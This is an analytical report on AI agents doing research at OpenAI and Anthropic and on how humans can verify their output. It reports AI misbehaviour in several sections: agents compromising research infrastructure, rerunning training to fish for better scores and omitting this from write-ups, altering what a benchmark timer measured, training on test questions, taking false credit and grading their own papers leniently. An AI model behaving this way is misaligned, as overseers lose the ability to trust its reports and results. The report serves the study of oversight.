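At OpenAI and Anthropic, people choose what to work on, steer agents through the longer tasks and decide which results to believe. Agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments. This division fits test results, which show that agents are still weaker at judgement than at proofs and engineering. Both companies have published figures from their own workplaces. These are fairly good evidence of who does what, but much weaker evidence of how much agents speed up research, and they don't show what a person adds to an agent that is already capable.

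### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted that AI systems would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

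Under this definition a person still has to turn a vague question into a well-defined task, and agents are weakest at that part of research. The definition also sets no success rate, so it's hard to tell what would have counted as missing the goal. In July, before the announcement, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks.

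By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The ratio measures activity rather than output. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person all morning, or spend six hours on a bug that a colleague would have spotted at once. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.)

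OpenAI also had an AI system estimate how long each delegated task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering on harder tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all analyzed tasks of that length unaided. The analysis leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which are probably more common in research than in routine coding. Interventions might also range from rescuing the agent to a researcher changing their mind.

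More recently, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents now finish 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That would put the 50 per cent time horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks at roughly two or three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam was therefore probably right that agents do much worse on companies' internal work, but this gap is about tenfold, far smaller than the 133-fold gap Naam estimated at a different success rate.

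### Who makes the decisions

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning is still "a minimal fraction" of what the agents write.

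That fraction alone is poor evidence about who makes the decisions. OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and stating a decision takes few tokens, whoever makes it. Writing a program may take thousands, while "drop the second experiment" takes about four. Human planning might look just as small on this measure, since Owen's interviewees thought it took little dedicated time.

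OpenAI's direct description of its practice is better evidence. OpenAI says people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They decided to pause work in July, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

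People have also given up some work that took much of their time but did not involve research judgement. Several OpenAI teams, for example, held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions and used the time to improve other systems.

### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure who typed the code, not how much engineers decided about it. An engineer who describes a change in three sentences and rejects two attempts at it may settle everything important about it, yet contributes no more lines than one who accepts the first attempt unread.

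According to an article by Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which isn't equivalent because output per engineer had already started to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity on either baseline.

One reason is that agents make it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. No company would have paid for that, so Anthropic gained a more reliable service but did not save four years of an engineer's time. METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before, on the new tasks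 they take up, and in the value of their work. It shows that the three can differ substantially.

Extra code also creates work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming done mainly by instructing an AI model, cites data on 22,000 developers across 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from AI companies, whose teams may manage the problem better.

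Even a true eightfold speed-up in coding wouldn't make research eight times as fast, because researchers do other things too. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) models the overall uplift $U$ as

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of a researcher's time spent on coding before AI, $g$ is how many times faster coding has become, and $\sigma$ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

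Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, $\sigma$ is zero and she becomes only about 1.8 times as productive. If she can switch to projects that need a lot of code and little else, $\sigma$ might be 2, which would make her 4.5 times as productive under the formula. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tests a range. These inputs are made up. Anthropic's eightfold figure can't simply be used as $g$, because engineers may also be spending more of their hours on code.

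When $\sigma$ is zero, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which is known as Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, although an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Employees also have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Success on open-ended sessions

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in employees' coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another Claude model grades the sessions and counts only those in which the agent clearly succeeded without the user having to correct it.

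Under that rule, the success rate depends on how carefully people check the work. If a researcher accepts a wrong explanation and finds out a week later, the session probably still counts as a success. A judge model from the same family as the agent may also miss the same mistakes. Employees choose which tasks to hand over, so the mix of tasks changes as they learn what Claude can do, and Anthropic warns that such changes can cause short-term swings. A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the 76 per cent rate covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate.

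"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning here than in the shadow evaluations. Anthropic uses it for problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Its example is a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

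Nobody knew in advance how to solve that problem, but people could check whether a solution worked, because the jobs would either crash or keep running. The agents that wrote the rejected papers had no such check. An agent could therefore succeed in three quarters of Anthropic's open-ended sessions and still fail at the kind of research those papers attempted.

### Direction-setting

Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. The work the company leaves to people is almost exactly research judgement, from choosing a problem to deciding to drop an approach.

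It also argues that this leaves people with less to do than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents now do well. If people spend their time setting direction, which is a few per cent of the work, each of them can direct far more work than before.

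The argument is persuasive for debugging and scaling, but less so for new training methods, even modest ones. In InnovationEval, agents failed to match a method that was a much smaller advance than the transformer. Incremental research still requires someone to choose which improvements to pursue.

Outsiders can check very little of what the companies report about themselves. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

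### How people judge their own gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Technical workers elsewhere give smaller estimates. METR (2026) asked them separately about speed, or how long their tasks take, and value, or how valuable they, their team or their leadership would find the work. The median estimate of the change in value among 349 respondents was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gives reasons to be sceptical even of that. A person might finish many tasks in half the time but gain little in value if those tasks are the ones that matter least.

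The reason for this caution is a trial from early 2025, which is out of date as a measure of AI but still the best evidence on how people misjudge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how METR recruited sixteen experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

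METR (2025) considers the evidence for this misjudgement stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost includes zero, so the true effect may have been tiny, but the whole interval is far from the speed-up the developers reported.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR's February update (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

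By then, however, developers had become so attached to AI that the experiment no longer worked. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part kept back some tasks for the same reason. One said that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which chance had denied them AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.)

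All of this removed the people and tasks with the most to gain, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Timing also became unreliable because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. It is therefore uncertain how large the speed-up was in late 2025 and whether developers were still overestimating it.

### The same task with two different models

METR avoided these problems in its November 2026 pilot by giving everyone the same task and an AI model, so nobody could hold back tasks or had to work without AI help. It found a 1.8-times speed-up from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6.

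METR counts hours of active human work, so part of the gain may come from Fable 5 needing less attention. That would free researchers for other work but wouldn't mean the script was ready sooner. The number also depends on the shape of the progress curve, because optimisation usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Where the curve is nearly flat, a slightly faster script can correspond to hours of extra work. This was also a pilot on one verifiable task, the kind of work that suits agents best.

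Knowing whether the people helped requires a comparison with agents working alone on the same script. If the agents did as well by themselves, the person's eight hours would have added nothing except the original request.

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. The switch allowed a test on ordinary work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 of these users on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Her control group was 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5, which let her subtract changes that affected everyone.

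The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

This is weaker evidence against Fable 5 than the title suggests. Before its release, about 93 per cent of the users' pull requests were already merged within a week, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 per cent were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90 per cent had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, not how long the change took to write or whether she attempted something harder because she had a better model.

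Still, the same developers opened about 5 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after access returned. If losing Fable 5 had nearly halved their productivity, one would expect that number to drop, although Hua had no reliable control group for it. METR's participants were also comparing Fable 5 with an older version of Opus, on a task where every further improvement counted.

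### When a person makes the result worse

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together many times outside AI companies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64, but they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, so on average the stronger of the two would have done better working by itself.

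The result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People alone scored 81 per cent at identifying birds, and the combination scored 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination scored 69, four points below the AI alone.

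Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A researcher who is worse at the task than the agent lacks this advantage, and some of her corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones.

Those experiments are also dated. Few involved anything like a modern agent, and most had people choose between a few fixed options. But the same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better of people or AI alone. Because the papers had to pass peer review first, most of the models in them are probably old by now. The researchers also checked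 only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

If the pattern holds for machine-learning work, people who keep intervening while an agent speeds up a kernel will probably make the result worse, unless they are among the few specialists who can still beat the agent. Their intervention should help when the job is to choose a research question or decide whether to trust a measure, since people are still better at both. Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that even within a single afternoon, the model's advice can be better at some moments and the researcher's own choice better at others.

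Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than those that didn't, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. OpenAI and Anthropic describe roughly this division in their own work, with people setting the direction and agents carrying it out. In the older experiments, by contrast, the person usually received the AI's answer and then made the final decision, which is closer to reviewing an agent's work.

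People may spend more of their time reviewing work as agents improve. METR (2026) describes a game in which three people simulated working with agents whose time horizon was 17 times that of the best models in February 2026. The players' estimates implied that such agents would make them about three times as productive as the February models did, or about 30 per cent more productive for each doubling of the horizon. They no longer had days to develop an idea before trying it, because the agents implemented it at once. The players spent all their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was near the limit.

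## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, if they can test the result without knowing how the agent produced it. Computer-checked proofs come close to meeting this condition. Benchmark scores are harder to check than they look, because what a score means depends on everything the agent tried before reporting it. Deciding whether a finding matters takes much the same skill as doing the research. Other AI models can help, and some have become very good at finding errors, but different models can miss the same errors. Agents also now produce more work than people can read.

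### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 means trying one divisor after another, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. A person who supervises agents more skilled than herself hopes that research works the same way, so that she can quickly check what an agent took a long time to find.

The multiplication is a conclusive check because she knows exactly what a right answer is, and because it doesn't matter how anyone found it. With research results, how they were found often matters. For example, a score of 58 from one training run is better evidence than the same score from an agent that trained forty models and reported the best.

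Checking can also be harder than doing. An agent can write a 500-line script in minutes, but a reader may need a day to be sure that it contains no serious mistake. She has to check the whole script to rule mistakes out, even though a single example would prove that one exists.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone understands it, so mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

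But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people meant. Suppose someone asks an agent to prove that a training method always finds the best weights if its step size is small enough. The agent defines "small enough" as "greater than zero and smaller than every positive number". No such number exists, so the theorem is true simply because no step size meets the condition. Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem will be useless to anyone training a model.

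Lean's conventions can cause subtler trouble. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean, though this does no harm if people remember the conventions.

People therefore have to read the statement, every definition it relies on, and the list of unproved assumptions, which Lean can print. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a few lines long. The hypothesis is that a certain function equals zero only along one line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from a known series of exceptions. Mathematicians had added the function's definition to Lean's library years earlier, which gave them time to find faults in it. Definitions an agent has just invented are riskier because nobody else has used them.

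This reading takes some mathematical skill, but far less than finding the proof, so it is the best example of people checking work beyond their own ability. Machine-learning research seldom takes the form of a formal proof. Even when Lean has checked a theorem about a learning method, someone still has to test experimentally whether real networks meet its assumptions.

### The best of ten runs

Scores are the usual evidence in machine learning, but InnovationEval shows how they can mislead. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 struggled to invent a better training method, both began repeating nearly identical training runs. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model's weights). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only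 in passing, and only for some metrics.

It's easy to work out how much this can gain. Suppose a new method has no effect at all, and chance alone scatters the scores of individual runs around the baseline in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one run lands no more than $x$ points above the baseline. The probability that ten independent runs all do so is $\Phi(x)^{10}$. The best run is equally likely to fall above or below the value of $x$ at which this equals one half:

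$$\Phi(x) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933, \qquad x \approx 1.5$$

The expected value of the best run is slightly higher, at 1.54 points. So an agent that runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result will seem, on average, to have improved the model by about 1.5 points. With a hundred runs, the average apparent improvement is 2.5 points.

Ordinary significance tests also fail here unless they allow for the selection. A useless method has a 5 per cent chance of beating the baseline by 1.64 points in a single run, but the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent.

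*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in InnovationEval also picked the best result for each data set separately, which inflates the average further. If a method is tested on four data sets with independent noise, some of the luck cancels out within each run, so the best of ten complete runs looks only about 0.8 points better on average. Picking the best run separately for each data set inflates the average by the full 1.5 points.

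The remedy is to retrain the winning version with new seeds. If its gain was luck, the new runs should show an average gain near zero. Four runs give a standard error of half a point, which is enough to expose a false gain of 1.5 points if the baseline is well measured. This check takes less compute than the ten original runs, and someone who couldn't invent a training method could still do it, as long as she knows it's needed.

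### What the checker has to know

She would not see the problem from the reported score alone. She has to find out how many runs the agent made, including those it abandoned, and whether they differed in anything that matters. She also has to estimate how much scores vary between seeds, and check whether the agent chose the best run using the same questions it then used for the final score. Finally, she needs to know how many runs the baseline got, because the best of ten runs will usually beat a single baseline run even if the two methods are identical.

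Most of this information is in the logs, so a checker who sees only the paper can't do the job, however expert she is.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and they barely acknowledged existing work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. To catch this, a checker has to know the literature and remove the supposed innovation to see whether the score falls (an ablation). Owen and Bye found no outright falsehoods, only misleading omissions. They can't say how far the models were cheating, confused or incoherent, but they conclude that people would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which weakens the reason for delegating it.

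### Gamed scores and broken graders

In the speedruns, agents have interfered with the measurement. When Claude Fable 5 tried to beat Hiverge's record on the CIFAR task, the scoring program scored its best attempt as a 22 per cent improvement. An audit that ran the solution 200 times put the legitimate gain at 7.6 per cent, from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, which was enough for a new record. Fable achieved this gain by training on shrunken images before moving to full-sized ones.

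Much of the rest came from changing what the clock measured. Across its attempts, Fable moved preparation outside the timed part of the program, let the chip cool for a minute before the clock started, and resubmitted the same code in the hope of getting a faster machine. In its notes, Fable mostly kept the word "genuine" for real improvements to the program, which helped to separate the two kinds of gain. Its summaries were less reliable. In one final report, Fable took credit for parts of the program it had been given at the start.

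The newsletter ImportAI describes a cruder form of cheating in PostTrainBench, where some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Rules against this help only if someone checks for violations.

Sometimes a measurement depends mostly on how the checker scores cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR tested Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

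Scores can also be wrong when nobody has cheated. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer service tasks that involved the airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. Only about half of its attempts got a score, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Liu graded those attempts under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning either agent, and the gap closed. In another case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error.

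Liu found these faults using only published files and proposes some safeguards that take little effort, such as reporting the share of attempts that the grader scored. A person could use that safeguard without being able to do any of the tasks.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Checking a whole paper means tracing many more numbers. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The 21 that passed came from only three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5.

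Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. The agents had not invented most of the unsupported numbers. About four in five were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might give a method's accuracy as 71.3 per cent when that figure came from a different model.

The obvious automatic test of a number an agent reports is to search the agent's files for it. This test accepts 87 to 95 per cent of misattributed numbers, because they do appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the text around the number with the label on each stored result, and requires a better match than it finds for similar decoy numbers. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of 85 numbers it certified.

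It certified only about a quarter of the numbers, though, and annotators could trace more than half of the rest. A certificate is good evidence that a number came from the right place, but a person still has to check the numbers without one. An AI verifier with the same evidence found more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

Tracing a number to its source takes more patience than scientific skill, so people with the files can do it for research they couldn't have carried out themselves. Tracing doesn't establish whether the experiment was a good one.

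### Judging whether a finding matters

To judge the agents' papers, a checker needs to know what a good experiment would have been. David Africa and Viet Nguyen could see what was wrong with the papers in the shadow evaluations because they had spent months on the same questions. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues quote Nguyen as finding it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". A reader without that background would have had to work out which experiments the question called for, which is a large part of doing the research.

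AI models aren't yet good substitutes for such a reader. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists assessed ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and whether they would favour adopting it. Automated evaluators, including the best current models, agreed only weakly with the scientists.

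This seems to be partly a matter of training. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the best general models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. That isn't a high standard, since two conference committees often disagree about the same paper. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings will probably learn this preference too. They worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and nobody knows how well the result applies to machine learning.

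Experts can instead write down their standards before the work starts. Lee and colleagues asked current and former scientists at US national laboratories to suggest follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up must establish. An AI agent turned the answers into lists of specific questions, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Another AI agent could then grade each follow-up paper question by question.

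The agents spent 1,943 hours writing the 135 papers, and grading them took 63 hours, so checking was about thirty times as fast as writing. But the 63 hours don't include the scientists' work on the standards, which is where they used their judgement. Their conditions were also necessary but not sufficient, so a paper could meet them and still be dull.

### Asking another AI to find the flaw

A person who can't find a flaw may still recognise it once someone points it out. AI critique relies on this. One model looks for faults in another's work, and a person has to check only the faults it reports.

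AI critics have improved quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) test whether AI models can detect errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. They needed such a tool because they had generated 1,000 papers with AI and could not pay people to review them all. Eighteen months ago, the first reasoning models caught about 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol caught 99 per cent. The price of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

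The 99 per cent figure comes from papers with only one error each. Models caught a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, as bad papers usually do. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott can't yet use it to decide which papers don't need a human reader. Their test covers types of error that people have already catalogued, which are probably easier to find than types nobody has thought of.

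A model that is good at catching errors won't necessarily report its own. Sol left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up. In *Into the Unknown*, reviewers judged that agents were too lenient in 58 of 64 assessments of their own papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

A separate reviewer avoids that problem but applies its own standards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a second AI judge that used a different company's model and a different scaffold. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order as the official judge but passed twice as many papers. A pass rate from a single AI judge is therefore hard to interpret by itself, though the ranking may be more reliable.

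Debate adds a second AI model to argue the other side. Suppose one model argues that a new training method works, and its opponent replies that the score is the best of ten reruns and points to the ten entries in the log. The judge, who may know little about post-training, only has to look at those entries. Supporters of debate hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones against a capable opponent.

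Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

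The judges in that experiment lacked information more than skill. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but that comparison gave mixed results on tasks where everyone had the same information.

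These experiments used models that are now very old and questions with known answers. They suggest that debate would help a supervisor with problems like the hidden reruns, where the evidence is in a log she hasn't read. They give much less reason to expect debate to help her decide whether a research question was worth asking, because no log entry settles that and two skilled debaters might only give her a persuasive case for each side.

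### Two reviewers and their blind spots

Anthropic looked back at the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai, the website for its models. It estimated that its automated Claude reviewer would have stopped about a third of those bugs before release if it had read every code change.

The engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs, so finding a third of them is a real addition to what people catch. The figure doesn't include false alarms, which take up engineers' time. It also covers only bugs that had caused an incident, and the reviewer may do better or worse on others.

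Adding a second reviewer of the same quality would help. If each misses two thirds of the bugs and their misses are independent, both miss

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$$

of them, so together they catch five ninths, or about 56 per cent. Three reviewers would catch 70 per cent, and eight would catch 96.

Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, however, because some bugs are harder to see than others. Suppose two reviewers each catch bugs of one kind two thirds of the time, but neither can recognise bugs of a second kind, which make up half of the total. Each reviewer still catches a third of all bugs. Together they catch eight ninths of the first kind and none of the second, which is four ninths of the total. The company will never catch more than half of the bugs by adding more such reviewers.

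More generally, let $q$ be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular bug, with average $\bar{q}$ across all bugs. If two reviewers have the same $q$ for each bug and otherwise succeed or fail independently, the share they catch is

$$1 - (1-\bar{q})^2 - \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

When all bugs are equally hard to see, the variance is zero and two reviewers together catch five ninths of them on average. The variance is highest when every reviewer always catches the same third of the bugs and misses the rest, so a second reviewer adds nothing.

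Two copies of one model probably share more blind spots than two different models do. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that a reviewer built on another model can find errors that a reviewer built on the author's own model misses, but they add that ability matters as much as independence. A weak reviewer is of little use even if its blind spots are unusual. A person who is worse at finding bugs than the AI reviewer can still be useful if she catches some that it tends to miss.

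### More work than people can read

People also run out of time. Suppose an engineer spends an hour a day reading her colleagues' changes. If everyone merges eight times as much code, as at Anthropic, reading it with the same care will take her eight hours, whether or not the extra code is valuable. She can read less carefully, leave more of the reading to an AI reviewer, or ask people to merge less.

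Scientists in other fields report similar pressure. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom use AI every day. The researchers said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output and a shift towards safer questions.

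Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, especially physical experiments and validation. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes this as a gap between what researchers can predict and what they can validate. Machine-learning research involves few physical experiments, so its researchers are more likely to run short of computing time and attention.

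The survey relies on people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. A growing backlog means that someone has to choose which ideas to test, but it isn't necessarily bad. A scientist with more good ideas than she can test may be better off than one with too few.

Scientists already seem to choose what to check. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more expertise. That is sensible if they can't check everything, because those answers would be the hardest to get right.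 The study came from OpenAI, and it can't show how often the scientists checked an answer without sending another message.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

A company could fall behind on review without knowing it, because unreviewed work causes no visible trouble until something fails. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and how this affects oversight. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work that needs review, or narrow it if agents make fewer errors than people.

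Five of the measures bear most directly on checking.

| Measure | What a company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on doing the work, directing agents and reviewing their output | Hours don't show how carefully anyone read |
| Defects | Faults in a random sample of AI-made work, how much review it had, and when the faults came to light | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
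| Tests of oversight systems | The share of deliberate sabotage that they detect in controlled experiments | Experiments may not resemble real work |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and the oversight people exercised | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Permissions | What agents may do without human approval | Agents may rarely use a permission they have |

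Chan and colleagues think time, decisions and permissions are the most feasible places to start. Tracking defects takes the most effort, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper, and faults may surface only long after publication. It also comes closest to showing the gap itself. If auditors examine 100 randomly chosen pieces of work and find faults in five, the company can estimate its defect rate at about 5 per cent, give or take two points, without anyone reading the rest.

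The measures are more useful together. Suppose a team spends ten hours a week reviewing 50 changes, or 12 minutes on each. A year later it still spends ten hours a week, but agents now produce 400 changes, which leaves a minute and a half for each. If the defect rate has stayed the same, the agents or the automated reviewers may have improved enough to make up for the shorter reviews. If it has risen, review is not keeping up with the number of changes.

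Anthropic's retrospective on past incidents is a partial version of the defect measure, but covers only one reviewer and one kind of failure. Outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It adds that some governments had begun to require transparency from AI developers, but that those rules didn't focus on indicators of how far AI research has been automated.

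## Do supervisors need a mental model of how an AI model behaves?

A company can estimate how often its agents go wrong by auditing a random sample of their work, and nobody has to understand the agents to do this. Finding the particular pieces of work that are wrong is harder when people can read only a fraction of them, because someone or something has to predict where the faults are. A supervisor can do this without knowing how a model works inside. Software can already predict faults fairly well in coding tasks that have automatic tests. In open-ended research, there are few graded failures for software to learn from, and people have often been poor at predicting how AI systems behave in experiments.

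### What a mental model is

In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works. Norman writes in his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* that its purpose is to let the person understand and anticipate what the system will do. People form these models by using a system and adjust them until they get workable results, though the models are usually not technically accurate.

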